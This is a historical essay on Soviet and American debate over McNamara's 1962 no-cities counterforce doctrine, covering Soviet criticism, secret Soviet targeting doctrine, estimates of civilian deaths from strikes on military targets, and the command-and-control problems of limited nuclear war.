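Khrushchev answered on 10 July 1962, twenty-four days after Ann Arbor, rejecting what he and his generals called McNamara's attempt to set "rules" for nuclear war. He assumed that both sides in a general war would have unlimited aims, and had already said in 1961 that neither could be expected "to concede defeat before resorting to the use of all weapons". If he was right, sparing Soviet cities would not protect American ones. This argument against the bargain has little to do with who fires first.

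Nine days later, Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, a former chief of the Soviet General Staff, accused the United States of planning a first strike. Writing in the armed forces' newspaper *Red Star* under the headline "A Suicidal Strategy", he called the Ann Arbor speech "concrete and practical evidence of preparation for a preventive war". A preventive war is one that a government starts at a time of its own choosing, whereas a pre-emptive war is a response to signs of an enemy attack. Sokolovsky overstated his case, because McNamara had spoken of responding to an attack. But the charge had some basis in the wording of the speech, because "a major attack on the Alliance" could include a non-nuclear one. The introduction to a 2011 reprint of the speech omits this possibility and describes a plan for retaliation if Moscow attacked NATO with nuclear weapons.

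Sokolovsky was also the chief editor of *Military Strategy*, a book by a group of Soviet officers published in 1962 and revised in 1963. The second edition has the fullest Soviet critique of the doctrine from these years, much of it technical. The critique begins with how the Sokolovsky group thought the Americans had arrived at the idea. By their account, American commanders had spent several years running computer war games to test different attacks on the Soviet Union. The games showed that strikes on cities would leave Soviet forces free to retaliate and wipe out the United States, while strikes on those forces could "significantly reduce" the damage to American cities, so the Americans chose to target the forces.

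That is a fair account of damage limitation, but it leaves out most of McNamara's bargain, including the withheld reserve and the idea that each side has a reason to stop while its cities survive. The offer to spare cities comes at the end, as a suggestion to the Soviet Union about rules. Soviet officers could have read the fuller version in American magazines, but they evidently thought the attack on weapons was the real policy and the restraint was presentation.

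The Soviet officers then asked whether the policy could work. They argued that most military targets were in or near cities, so Moscow could hardly be expected to believe in a rule of sparing cities. American critics had said the same. Citing the Western press, the officers added that if the United States and its allies moved their bases away from cities to make the rule workable, the Soviet Union would take the move as preparation for an attack. Mass shelters, which they thought the strategy also needed, could give the same impression. Any government that takes its side of a city-sparing bargain seriously will do things in peacetime that look like getting ready for war.

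The officers listed five things that a counterforce strategy needs:

- reconnaissance good enough to find the targets;
- large numbers of accurate, reliable missiles, since there are many more military targets than cities;
- dependable command, warning and communications;
- careful planning, with computers, for the whole alliance;
- surprise.

They thought American satellites could take photographs with a resolution of two metres and might reach 60 centimetres by the later 1960s. But they expected the Americans to fall behind in locating Soviet missiles as the Soviet Union put them in dispersed silos, on mobile launchers and at sea. They also objected that the Polaris missile, which Washington wanted for its reserve, could hit only large cities, the targets the strategy was supposed to avoid.

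Their strongest technical argument was that even if the Americans could always destroy the same percentage of the Soviet force, the number of surviving warheads would rise as the force grew. If 90 percent were destroyed, 30 warheads would survive from a force of 300 and 100 from a force of 1,000. The officers predicted that American political leaders would lose faith in counterforce even sooner than soldiers would, because no commander working from fragmentary intelligence could promise them certain results.

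From all this they concluded that a strategy of winning by destroying armed forces "cannot be based on the idea of a 'retaliatory strike'" and must rely on surprise. That conclusion is too strong, because in the third row of the table the United States has absorbed 200 warheads and still gains by destroying 90 more. It could not win that way, but McNamara was offering a smaller disaster and a chance to negotiate. Still, counterforce does lose much of its value in retaliation, and anyone who counts on it will be tempted to go first.

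Two other passages in the same edition weaken the accusation. In one, the Sokolovsky group reported that American experts saw less and less chance of strategic surprise, because new warning systems could detect missile launches. If counterforce depends on surprise and surprise is becoming harder to achieve, the strategy is a declining danger. In the other, they wrote that the Americans did not intend to confine themselves to military targets and planned to strike above all at cities, the population and the economy. They were thus accusing Washington of planning both to disarm the Soviet Union by surprise and to bomb its cities. One plan could include both, as SIOP-62 did, but the no-cities doctrine is sincere in the first accusation and a lie in the second.

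By late 1963 Soviet writers had begun to object to the charge that their position was more brutal than the American one. In March Colonel Morozov criticized an article by the American columnist Joseph Alsop in *Red Star* and denied that stressing military targets made American doctrine more humane. In November Igor Glagolev and Valentin Larionov responded in *International Affairs*, a Moscow foreign-policy journal, to Western commentators who called the Soviet concept rigid because it set no limit on the use of nuclear weapons once war began. They argued that an agreement on limits would "legalise" nuclear war and that refusing one was more humanitarian.

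Some of McNamara's American critics also argued that planning to limit a nuclear war made one more thinkable, and the argument deserves a better hearing than it usually gets. But Soviet spokesmen insisted that governments should discuss only how to prevent a war, never how to make it less destructive. That position did not address a war that neither side wanted and that began through accident or misjudgement, which was the case McNamara had raised at Ann Arbor.

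The Soviet Union also had practical reasons for rejecting the idea. It had fewer missiles than the United States, and its own analysts said a counterforce strategy needed many. It had put money and prestige into bombs of tens of megatons, which were poorly suited to sparing civilians. It also relied on secrecy, and the Soviet press gave almost no figures for the missile force apart from an ambiguous remark by Khrushchev in January 1963 about 80 to 120 missiles. A side that is weaker than it admits may deter best by refusing to discuss limits, so Khrushchev's insistence that there could be no rules was useful to him whether or not he believed it.

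V. Pechorkin argued in *International Affairs* in March 1963 that American secrecy would endanger cities. Because the American Secretary of Defense would not tell Moscow exactly where American weapons were, the Soviet Union would have to use very large warheads to blanket wide areas, and in densely populated countries these would inevitably hit cities too. In terms of the formula, a bigger lethal radius would make up for a poor aiming point. Pechorkin meant this as an objection to McNamara, but he was also frankly describing what a Soviet strike against military targets would have done to Western Europe.

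### Moscow's own target list

Soviet doctrine gave priority to counterforce even while Soviet spokesmen were attacking it. Both editions of *Military Strategy* call for simultaneous strikes on military and civilian targets to deprive the enemy of the military, political and economic means of making war. The most important targets were the enemy's nuclear delivery systems, especially long-range forces, which posed the greatest threat. Other major forces, the economy, the command system and further strategic targets followed.

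The Sokolovsky group justified this order by arguing that the enemy's long-range weapons were far from any battlefield, and that unless Soviet forces destroyed or neutralised them "it is impossible to protect the country's vital centers from destruction". This is damage limitation, the same purpose that they had attributed to the Americans a few chapters earlier and condemned as aggressive. By their own rule that a strategy of destroying the enemy's forces cannot rest on retaliation, Soviet strategy would be aggressive too.

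A doctrine like this needs far more weapons than a threat against cities, perhaps more than the Soviet Union had. The first edition said there was "a real possibility" of hitting military and civilian targets simultaneously with the means at hand. The second edition added "for us" after "possibility", which may reflect new missiles deployed in the year between editions, or only a wish to sound confident.

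Soviet generals also adjusted their message to the audience. In February 1964 General Pavel Kurochkin wrote in *Moscow News*, a paper for foreign readers, that the Soviet Union had enough nuclear weapons to turn an aggressor's bases, launching sites and military centres to ashes. He did not mention cities. The next day Marshal Nikolai Krylov, who commanded the strategic missile forces, boasted in *Izvestiia*, the government newspaper, about the number of Soviet missiles and warheads, and the only targets he mentioned were cities.

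The Soviet position is partly defensible. Part of the complaint against McNamara was that he had disguised a first strike as a humane policy, and nobody could accuse Moscow of the same, because it never claimed that it would spare anybody's cities. But Soviet officers objected most strongly to the logic of aiming at weapons, and they were in no position to object to that because they meant to do it themselves.

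### What Soviet officers told one another

Soviet public statements about nuclear war were meant for enemies as well as friends, so Soviet generals may have held different views in private. *Soviet Strategic Doctrine for the Start of War* (Halpern, 1962), a study for the CIA dated 3 July 1962, seventeen days after McNamara's Ann Arbor speech, analysed top-secret Soviet military writing that the agency had obtained. Its main source was a collection of articles that the Soviet Defence Ministry had started in early 1960 so that senior officers could argue frankly. Only army commanders and their superiors received it. None of the documents was later than the autumn of 1961, so they show what Soviet officers believed before McNamara made his proposal but not how they reacted to it.

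They believed that a general war would probably begin with a surprise American attack, and that the danger was growing. General Babadzhanyan, who commanded the Odessa military district, discussed this in an issue of the collection that went to press on 13 January 1961, a week before Kennedy took office. He thought the West was not yet a grave threat, because it could not prevent a devastating Soviet counterblow. He cited what he called American admissions that only half of their missiles would reach their targets, which would cap p in the formula at one half even for a perfectly accurate warhead. But he expected the West to become able to destroy the Soviet Union's most important installations in a single surprise attack, and he wanted a new strategy before that happened. He was describing the American counterforce threat to his colleagues as real, in secret, eighteen months before Sokolovsky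 denounced it in public.

It is less clear whether the political leaders shared the fear. Halpern thought they might have little real fear of a surprise attack. He recalled that Khrushchev had told an American visitor in 1958 that the United States could not start a war because of its constitutional system. The generals, whose job was to plan for war if deterrence failed, took the possibility of such an attack very seriously.

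Their remedy was to strike first. Babadzhanyan wrote that if an enemy had plainly decided on war and diplomacy had failed, Soviet forces must "wreck the enemy strike" with everything available. In the same issue General Pavlovsky, a deputy chief of the General Staff, described this as a powerful blow at the right moment against industrial centres, missile, air and naval bases, nuclear stockpiles and the main groupings of troops. By July 1961 Babadzhanyan was writing as though this were official policy. In October Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the Defence Minister, told the Communist Party congress that the armed forces must learn to break up an aggressor's plans with "a timely and devastating blow". Halpern took this speech as the public announcement of a doctrine of pre-emption. He found no sign that the Soviet Union intended to start a war unless it believed a Western attack was imminent,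 but he added that military sources alone could not show what the political leaders intended.

The Soviet public position was therefore misleading. *Soviet Military Thought on Future War* (Halpern, 1962), an earlier study based on open publications, noted that Moscow had disavowed both preventive and pre-emptive war even while its Defence Minister hinted at the need for pre-emption. Soviet political theory made this evasion easier, because it held that a Soviet first strike could be defensive but an American one could not. A Defence Ministry book that went to press in December 1959 said that attacking first in a military sense did not contradict the defensive character of a war for the socialist fatherland.

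On cities, the secret material is less bloodthirsty than the speeches. In July 1961 an official bulletin for the missile troops set out the targets for missiles with a range of 1,100 nautical miles, enough to reach Western Europe but not the continental United States. Halpern thought that the list was in order of priority:

- strategic missile launch sites;
- places that make, assemble or store nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them;
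- large airfields and air and naval bases;
- centres of political administration and military industry;
- communications centres;
- large factories and power stations;
- arsenals and depots;
- strategic reserves and other targets deep in the enemy's rear.

No classified list that Halpern saw included a target chosen simply for its population. General Gastilovich, who wanted to destroy whole countries in Western Europe, was in a small minority, and he assumed that the Soviet Union had been hit first. General Tolkonyuk argued for striking only the main members of the Western alliance and only as many targets as the operation required. So when Khrushchev and Malinovsky boasted about reducing small countries to radioactive desert, they were not describing the official mission of the missile forces.

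Still, the list differs greatly from McNamara's proposal. Ministries, factories, power stations and telephone exchanges are in cities, so a planner working down the list would have destroyed the centres of London, Paris and Bonn without targeting their inhabitants. The Americans could say much the same about SIOP-62, which targeted military installations close to towns. Neither the list nor the articles suggest holding back from the lower categories to see whether the enemy would do the same. Halpern reported that Soviet doctrine called for launching the missiles suddenly and *en masse*.

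The no-cities doctrine also depended on somebody in Moscow being willing to pause. Halpern noted that the secret articles made no explicit allowance for a break in local fighting between the superpowers so that diplomats could arrange a cease-fire. Pavlovsky came closest when he remarked that an attack on a Soviet ally could "scarcely" remain local, which was at least less rigid than Malinovsky's public statement that it would inevitably become a world nuclear war. Halpern feared that the need to forestall an American attack might lead Moscow to act before anyone could settle the original quarrel. The second edition of *Military Strategy* allowed that a nuclear war growing out of a local conflict might take a different form from one that began with a surprise attack, but it did not suggest that cities might be spared.

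Soviet officers' private views mostly matched the public line. They feared an American first strike and expected a general war to be total. The difference was that they planned to strike first. This matters for the bargain, because a force that fires at the first convincing warning gives the other side no chance to show restraint.

Interviews conducted three decades later add evidence, though about a later period. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), a Pentagon study, records conversations with former Soviet officials and officers, among them Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and General Andrian Danilevich. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), a doctoral thesis, compares such testimony with the American interpretations of the time. One general described a 1972 command exercise at which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack was expected to kill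 80 million Soviet people and destroy 85 percent of industry (National Security Archive, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, 2009). When Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor as party leader, had to push a button, he "trembled" and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

This is one man's recollection from some twenty years later, and staff officers may choose a worst case for an exercise. Even so, an attack that destroyed 85 percent of a country's industry would not spare its cities. Ten years after Ann Arbor, the people who prepared that briefing either did not expect American restraint or did not think it would make much difference. Brezhnev's reaction suggests that Soviet leaders feared nuclear war itself, whatever the Americans promised, and were hardly looking for a chance to start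 one.

### McNamara's defence

In Stewart Alsop's article of December 1962, McNamara answered the accusation. He said the implications of his strategy were "exactly the opposite" of a first strike, because a country with "a sure second-strike capability" would be under no pressure to strike first. A government needs to strike first only if it expects to lose its weapons by waiting, and the United States was buying submarines and hardened silos so that its weapons would survive an attack.

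This was right as a description of American fears. A reserve that can survive an attack removes the main reason commanders of exposed bombers had for launching early, and McNamara deserves credit for making it the centre of his policy. But governments also strike first because they expect to gain by it. In the example above, the United States would face 180 fewer Soviet warheads if it struck first, however many Polaris submarines it had.

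The reserve could even make a first strike more attractive. An attacker who destroys most of his enemy's weapons still has to worry about the rest. His best protection is a large force aimed at the enemy's surviving cities and a promise to spare them if the enemy does not retaliate. That is the no-cities doctrine with the Americans moving first, and Kaysen had proposed it for Berlin in 1961. Moscow had presumably not seen his memorandum, and Kennedy never ordered the raid. But Sokolovsky's accusation matched an option that officials in Washington had worked out on paper, including the number of aircraft.

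Moscow would have found it hard to tell from the number of American missiles whether Washington was planning a first strike or only wanted to limit the damage after a Soviet attack. Suppose the Soviet Union has fired 200 of its 300 warheads, each from its own silo. If the Americans cannot see which silos are empty, they must attack all 300 to be sure of hitting the 100 that still hold missiles. If each warhead has a one-half chance of destroying a silo and the Americans assign four to each, they need 1,200 warheads, the same number as for a first strike on the full force. An American general who wanted only to limit the damage would therefore ask Congress for the same weapons as a general planning a first strike. Satellites that could spot empty silos would reduce the number of warheads needed after a Soviet attack, but they would also help the Americans find the full silos.

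McNamara's answer also explained only why the United States would feel no pressure to fire first, and left out the growing pressure on the Soviet Union. Halpern described that pressure in a secret paper for the U.S. government. He thought the growth of American forces made Moscow less likely to start a war deliberately, because the punishment would be so terrible, but more likely to pre-empt in a crisis, because Soviet generals doubted that they would have enough left to retaliate with. He stressed that the American force had this effect "even though it was conceived here as primarily a retaliatory" force. He also thought that Soviet leaders would act without certain proof of an American decision to attack, since they could hardly expect to get it.

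On the available evidence, Soviet spokesmen were wrong to say that McNamara was preparing a preventive war, and their own planners had adopted much of what they denounced. But they were right that the weapons he wanted would be most useful to the side that fired first. McNamara could have eased Soviet fears by buying too few accurate missiles to attack the whole Soviet force. That would have meant giving up much of the damage limitation he was offering Americans and their allies, which he was not ready to do in 1962, although he soon stopped promoting the doctrine.

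## How many civilians die when only military targets are struck

Even if both sides had kept to the no-cities bargain, the war would have killed millions of civilians, and whether the bargain lasted would have depended on how many. A government that had lost a tenth of its people might still think its cities worth protecting, but one that had lost a third might have less reason to stop and might not believe that the enemy was sparing anyone. The Pentagon's estimates of deaths in such a war could double or halve depending on the assumed height at which Soviet bombs exploded.

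### How an attack on weapons reaches civilians

Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, divided counterforce targets into soft and hard ones. Soft targets are on the surface and include large airbases, naval bases and harbours, radars, and concentrations of troops. Hard targets are mainly missiles in silos, with some buried command posts.

Attacks on soft targets such as ports and airfields kill civilians mostly by blast and fire, because these targets tend to have towns beside them. A one-megaton bomb that explodes high over an airbase will flatten ordinary houses about four miles away. *Counterforce and Damage-Limiting Capabilities in Central War, 1970*, a RAND study by Hoffman, Averch and colleagues (1963), tabulated the percentage of American industrial capacity that lay close to each type of military target.

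Attacks on hard targets kill by fallout. Only the intense pressure close to an explosion will crush a silo, so an attacker sets off his warheads on the ground or just above it. The fireball sucks up soil, radioactive material sticks to the particles, and they come down over the next day or so along the path of the wind. When a bomb explodes higher up, its radioactive debris stays in fine particles that drift for weeks or months, and most of the radioactivity has gone by the time they land. Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan's handbook *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977) puts the height above which a bomb of W kilotons causes little local fallout at roughly

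H = 180 × W^0.4 feet

For one megaton this is about 2,900 feet.

The radiation fades quickly. The dose rate falls roughly as t^−1.2, where t is the time since the explosion, so it drops by a factor of ten whenever t grows sevenfold. Suppose fallout reaches a farming town seven hours after the burst, and the dose rate there, projected back to one hour after the burst, would be 1,000 rads an hour. The total outdoor dose between seven hours and two weeks is then

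5 × 1,000 × (7^−0.2 − 336^−0.2) ≈ 1,800 rads

A dose of about 450 rads kills roughly half the people who receive it. Civil defence planners rate a shelter by its protection factor (PF), the number by which it divides the outdoor dose. If the outdoor dose were 1,800 rads, people in a building with a PF of 3 would receive about 600 rads, and most would die. A basement with a PF of 10 would cut the dose to 180 rads, and nearly all would live. Estimates of the deaths from a counterforce attack therefore vary widely depending on what the analyst assumes about basements and whether people stay in them.

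Missile defences would not have solved this problem. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, McNamara told a House committee in January 1962 that even a very effective antimissile system would not stop fallout from bombs that exploded on the ground outside the defended area. He thought fallout shelters should come first because they were the cheapest way to save lives. Congress would not pay for the programme he wanted, and by 1966 he had stopped asking for it. By then he also believed that no American force could keep American deaths below tens of millions, even by striking first.

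### The figures McNamara took to Athens

At Athens, McNamara told the NATO ministers that a nuclear war in 1966 might kill 75 million Americans and 115 million Europeans if both sides attacked cities and forces, or 25 million Americans and somewhat fewer Europeans if they attacked only military targets. He also used the American figures in public. *Promise and Power*, Shapley's biography of McNamara (reposted on a blog in 2013), reports that he called 25 million deaths "preferable" to 75 million. Shapley thinks it was politically unwise to talk like this when the Berlin crisis had just made Americans feel the horror of nuclear war.

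The same figures appear in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966*, a top-secret paper dated 17 February 1962 and marked preliminary. It gives three estimates for a Soviet first strike.

| Soviet first strike in 1966 | American deaths | West European deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Military targets and cities | 75 million | 115 million |
| Military targets only, ground bursts | 56 million | 85 million |
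| Military targets only, air bursts over soft targets | 25 million | 15 million |

McNamara gave the ministers the lower of the two estimates for a strike on military targets. For the same targets, using air bursts instead of ground bursts over soft targets lowers the estimate by 31 million American deaths and 70 million European deaths. Of the 75 million Americans who would die if cities were also struck, a Soviet decision to spare American cities would save 19 million with ground bursts and 50 million with air bursts. McNamara's offer at Ann Arbor did not mention burst height. Soviet planners would make that choice, and they had military reasons to prefer ground bursts in some places, since these crater runways and reach buried command posts.

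The analysts also assumed that about 80 percent of Americans and Soviet citizens would have improvised protection against fallout. Without it, they expected casualties in the two countries to rise by 50 to 80 percent, depending on the type of strike. If those percentages applied to the lowest American estimate, it would rise from 25 million to about 38 to 45 million. The analysts assumed no civil defence in Western Europe, which partly explains why ground bursts were so much worse there.

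Figures in the same paper support Soviet suspicions. If the United States struck first and caught the Soviet Union without warning, Soviet retaliation against both cities and forces would kill 38 million Americans, compared with 75 million in a Soviet first strike on the same kinds of target. Striking first would save 37 million Americans, nearly twice as many as Soviet city-sparing would save if Moscow used ground bursts. The advantage would shrink to 13 million if the Soviet Union had usable warning. An American president could not have counted on surprise, but these figures would have given a Soviet general reason to fear an American first strike beyond the wording of the commencement address.

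The estimates also cast doubt on the value of holding missiles in reserve. For the two cases in which the Soviet Union attacked only military targets, the analysts held back the Polaris A-3 missiles "for war termination bargaining" and estimated that firing them at Soviet cities would kill another 30 to 35 million people. But with 15 minutes' warning, an American counterattack on military targets using ground bursts would already have killed 33 million, so the United States would have been threatening to kill about as many Soviet citizens as it had just killed while trying to avoid civilian deaths.

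Kaysen had guessed in 1961 that a raid on Soviet bomber and missile bases would kill fewer than a million people. The 1962 paper put Soviet deaths from an American first strike on military targets at 25 million with air bursts and 55 million with ground bursts. Much of the difference probably comes from the target lists. Kaysen counted 88 aiming points, while the Pentagon's list for mid-1967 had 1,407 in the Soviet bloc, excluding cities. Planners assigned four warheads to each of the hundred hardened missile silos on that list.

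### From 800,000 deaths to 20 million

In 1974, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger, who was asking for more limited nuclear options, told a Senate subcommittee that a Soviet attack on all the American ICBM silos, with a single one-megaton warhead on each silo, would kill about 800,000 people. The senators asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of Congress, to review the figure, and its panel of outside experts concluded that the Pentagon's estimates were substantially too low. The Pentagon then recalculated with other weapons, burst heights, winds and assumptions about shelter. The new totals ran into the millions, and to around 20 million in the worst cases, according to Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel's 1976 article "Limited Nuclear War".

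The range was still as wide a few years later. An appendix to OTA's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) summarises government estimates for a Soviet strike on the ICBM silos alone. They differ mainly because the analysts assumed different warheads. The last column converts the percentages into deaths, for a population of about 220 million.

| Two warheads on each silo | Americans killed | Number |
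|---|---|---|
| Both 550 kilotons, both air bursts | 1 percent | 2.2 million |
| Both 550 kilotons, one air and one surface burst | 3 percent | 6.6 million |
| Both 3 megatons, one air and one surface burst | 8 percent | 18 million |
| Both 3 megatons, both surface bursts | 10 percent | 22 million |

In the 550-kiloton attack, deaths triple if one of the two warheads explodes on the surface. A Soviet planner might well choose a surface burst to improve his odds of destroying the silo, even if he had no wish to kill farmers in Missouri or Nebraska.

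For a strike on all American nuclear forces, including bomber and submarine bases, the appendix attributes most of the variation in estimated deaths to the different assumptions that the Pentagon and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) made about shelter. If everyone had a protection factor (PF) of at least 25, fewer than 1 percent of Americans would die. If 90 percent of people used shelters with a PF between 10 and 1,000, 3 percent would die. With the civil defence that the country actually had, 7 percent would die, and if everyone had a PF of only 3, 11 percent would die, or about 24 million people. (The appendix's summary table puts the top of the low range at 5 percent rather than 3.) The lowest estimates therefore assume a civil defence programme that did not exist. OTA warned that the studies left out many imponderables, most of which would make things worse, and thought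 the comparisons between attacks more useful than the absolute numbers. For attacks on nuclear forces, it expected about as many non-fatal injuries as deaths.

The death toll depends heavily on what counts as a military target. Adding "other military targets" to the nuclear forces raised estimated American deaths to between 14 and 27 percent of the population. This category included military headquarters, emergency operating centres and state capitals, and the studies assumed damage to 95 percent of the capitals. Adding economic targets raised deaths to between 35 and 77 percent. McNamara's estimates for a strike on military targets, 25 to 56 million deaths, were about 13 to 28 percent of the 1966 population. That is close to the OTA range for nuclear forces plus other military targets, and well above the range for nuclear forces alone. The Soviet warheads of the two periods differed, so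 the match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that the "military forces" of the no-cities doctrine included many targets in towns.

American weapons would have killed a smaller share of Soviet citizens. The government studies estimated that an American attack on all Soviet nuclear forces would kill 5 percent or less of the population. OTA attributed the difference to smaller American warheads and to the studies' assumption that the Soviet Union would strike first, leaving the United States to retaliate with its surviving weapons.

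In the 1980s a group at Princeton University argued that even the higher government estimates missed important causes of death. William Daugherty, Barbara Levi and Frank von Hippel, in "The Consequences of 'Limited' Nuclear Attacks on the United States" (1986), estimated that an attack with about 3,000 Soviet warheads on American nuclear forces and their supporting bases and command posts would kill between 13 and 34 million people. The range is wide partly because they used two models of deaths near an explosion. One inferred deaths from blast pressure, as government analysts usually did, and the other allowed for large fires, which can kill people well beyond the area of heavy blast damage. They also considered that radiation might kill at lower doses than the government assumed. In a companion study of the Soviet Union, the group estimated that a comparable American attack would kill 15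 to 32 million people.

Faster computers have since made it possible to use real weather. In 2023 Sébastien Philippe, also at Princeton, simulated an attack on the 450 remaining American ICBM silos using the recorded winds for each day of 2021. He found that fallout could kill several million people even if they had warning and stayed sheltered for at least four days, and perhaps twice as many if they did not. Because the wind changes direction, more than 300 million people in the United States, southern Canada and northern Mexico live where they could receive a lethal dose on some days. The death toll depends so much on the weather that an attacker could not guarantee it in advance. Philippe's estimates cover only fallout from strikes on the silos, which are in some of the most sparsely populated parts of the country.

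### Whether the attacked side could tell

The no-cities bargain required the attacked government to recognise restraint during the attack. The radars that gave about 15 minutes' warning of Soviet missiles could count warheads and estimate roughly where they would land, but could not show whether a warhead falling towards an airfield beside a city was aimed at the runway or the houses, or at what height it would explode.

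No one could be sure, either, that the first warheads were the whole attack. On 20 July 1961 Kennedy and the National Security Council heard a briefing on an imaginary Soviet surprise attack in the autumn of 1963. The attack opened with submarine-launched missiles striking the bases of the Strategic Air Command and left 48 to 71 million Americans "killed outright", according to the National Security Archive (2014). A strike on the bomber force alone would have looked much the same at first to an officer at a warning centre. McNamara said in January 1964 that a Soviet attack would probably arrive over a considerable period and not in one salvo. He meant that there would be time to respond deliberately, but a slow attack also makes it harder to know when the attacker has finished. If no bombs have hit the cities after an hour, the enemy may be sparing them or may not have attacked them yet.

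In a 1966 paper on McNamara's thinking, the staff of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that it "is not clear" how he expected the Soviets to destroy American bases and weapons without serious damage to urban areas, or how the United States would tell an attack on forces from one on cities. The Chiefs had raised a similar doubt with Kennedy in 1961. They had an interest in this argument, since many officers disliked limits on targeting, but it does not depend on their motives.

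The number of deaths would not have shown whether the enemy was sparing cities. The Pentagon's estimate of 56 million American deaths from ground bursts on military targets falls within the range of 48 to 71 million for the 1961 scenario, and most fallout victims would die over days and weeks, after the president had to decide on his reply. Surviving cities would be better evidence, because if New York and Chicago were still standing the next morning, a government that could still communicate would know that the enemy had left out the country's largest targets. This is the strongest reason to think restraint might eventually become visible, and it was more realistic with air bursts than with ground bursts. But strikes on command posts could keep leaders from learning which cities had survived, and Leitenberg noted that even a small attack of this kind could leave a country unable to use its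 forces for counterforce purposes.

### Small and accurate weapons

All these estimates up to the 1980s assumed warheads of hundreds of kilotons or several megatons. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argue that accuracy has changed the calculation. In "The Nukes We Need" (2009), they used a Pentagon computer model to compare two ways of attacking 20 Chinese missile silos. The model predicted three to four million deaths from high-yield warheads and fewer than a thousand from low-yield bombs set off above the ground. Like Kaufmann in the 1950s, they were concerned with credibility. They wanted the United States to keep accurate low-yield weapons because an enemy might believe that a president would use them.

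By the cube-root rule, a 5-kiloton bomb has a little over a fifth of the lethal radius of a 500-kiloton one. To have the same chance of destroying a silo, it must land about 22 metres from the target on average, compared with 100 metres for the larger bomb. Guided bombs can come near this accuracy. The small bomb makes a hundredth of the radioactive material, and by Glasstone and Dolan's formula it causes little local fallout if it explodes above roughly 340 feet, compared with about 2,200 feet for the large one. As yield falls, this height shrinks slightly faster than the lethal radius, so a small bomb can more easily crush a silo without lifting much soil.

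Most of the objections concern how the enemy could respond. It can rebuild its silos to withstand more pressure. Leitenberg pointed out that a missile with moderate accuracy and yield could seriously threaten a silo built for 300 pounds per square inch, but probably not one built for 2,000. That much hardening would cut the lethal radius by nearly half, and a warhead that had a 94 percent chance of destroying the silo would have not much better than an even chance. The attacker would then have to use more bombs, larger ones or ground bursts, and the fallout would return. The enemy can also put missiles on trucks, which the attacker may have to target with larger explosions over wider areas.

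Only aircraft can deliver the most accurate low-yield bombs, and they take hours to reach targets deep inside a large country. A government that detects them may fire its missiles before they arrive. The deaths from a counterforce war include those caused by this retaliation, which the attacker's use of small weapons does not limit. Hoffman and colleagues warned in 1963 that even very effective strikes on land-based missiles could leave the Soviet Union able to do great damage with submarine-launched missiles.

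Lieber and Press's numbers show that attacking a small force of silos in remote country need not cause mass civilian death. They are less reassuring about a war between large nuclear powers, where the targets would include ports, headquarters and airfields beside cities. Radar also cannot distinguish a low-yield warhead on a ballistic missile from a high-yield one, so the government under attack would learn the yield only when the warhead exploded.

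## Keeping control of a limited nuclear war

A government that recognises its enemy's restraint can match it only if it still controls its own forces. In January 1962, five months before McNamara's Ann Arbor speech, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised him that a national command system able to survive an attack was "an absolute prerequisite" for controlled response.

Massive retaliation requires much less of a command system than fighting in stages does. One person with authority has to survive and send a short message, and enough crews have to receive it. To fight in stages, a president has to find out which targets the enemy has hit and which it has spared, choose a reply, send different orders to different forces, and hold the rest back for days or weeks while seeking an agreement. The physicist Ashton Carter (1985) examined these tasks in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, an article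 in *Scientific American*.

### Leaders, links and a reserve that can wait

A fixed command bunker for the president is at least as vulnerable as a missile silo, so the United States relied on aircraft. From 1961 the Strategic Air Command kept at least one flying command post, code-named Looking Glass, in the air at all hours with a general on board. By the 1980s the president also had modified Boeing 747s waiting on the ground. The Soviet Union had no way to aim at such a plane in flight, but a missile from a submarine near the American coast could reach its base within ten minutes, and the crew needed several minutes to board, start the engines and take off. A general in the air could pass on an order to retaliate, but the no-cities bargain required someone with the authority to offer terms, and the arrangements for keeping such a person alive were secret.

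The president would also need to know what had happened. Carter thought collecting this information was perhaps the most important use of the warning sensors, because it would be hard to get once the warheads had landed. In the late 1980s the United States planned to put detectors on navigation satellites that could locate each nuclear explosion to within a fraction of a kilometre. They would have shown a president that bombs had hit airfields and missed the cities, which no satellite could do in 1962. But in a war of several rounds the sensors would have to keep working after the first. The warning system could also be wrong, as it was in the summer of 1980, when a faulty component at the American warning centre generated false reports of a Soviet attack. Officers dismissed them because the numbers changed erratically and the world was calm, but Carter feared a less obvious fault at a tenser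 time.

Orders then have to reach the weapons. Nuclear explosions can block long-distance radio for long periods by disturbing the upper layers of the atmosphere that bend high-frequency signals back to earth. One explosion several hundred kilometres up could also send an electromagnetic pulse, a surge that can damage electronic equipment, across the whole United States. Engineers had trouble predicting the damage because complicated systems can fail in many ways.

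A reserve becomes harder to control the longer it waits. Carter pointed out that if the power lines went down, the missile silos' backup generators and batteries would eventually run out. Satellites would fail without instructions from the ground, and bombers would need surviving airfields. Submarines could wait longest, so McNamara wanted Polaris for the reserve, but they were hard to reach because seawater blocks most radio waves. In peacetime they listened to large transmitters on land that an attacker could easily destroy. If those were destroyed, the Navy would depend on aircraft trailing antennas several miles long, and a submarine had to limit its depth and speed to hear them. Carter saw no fundamental reason why a mixture of such links should be less reliable than the links to the silos.

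Crews must fire when ordered and only then. A submarine that has lost contact can't reliably do both. If the captain waits for an order that never comes, his missiles no longer deter attacks on cities. If he has permission to fire after a long silence, he may end a truce he hasn't heard about. Bombers posed less of a problem because their crews flew home if they received no order to go on.

### Ball's case against controlled response

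Desmond Ball, a strategist at the Australian National University, used these weaknesses to argue against the whole idea of controlled nuclear war in "Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?" (1981). According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Strategist calls limited nuclear war 'nonsense'*, Ball considered the American and Soviet command systems uncoordinated collections of parts, unsuited to conducting or ending a nuclear war. An enemy could jam them, feed them false signals or destroy them, even if they were reinforced with more concrete. Flying command posts would last only about three days, because crews tire, engines run out of oil and the landing fields would probably be gone.

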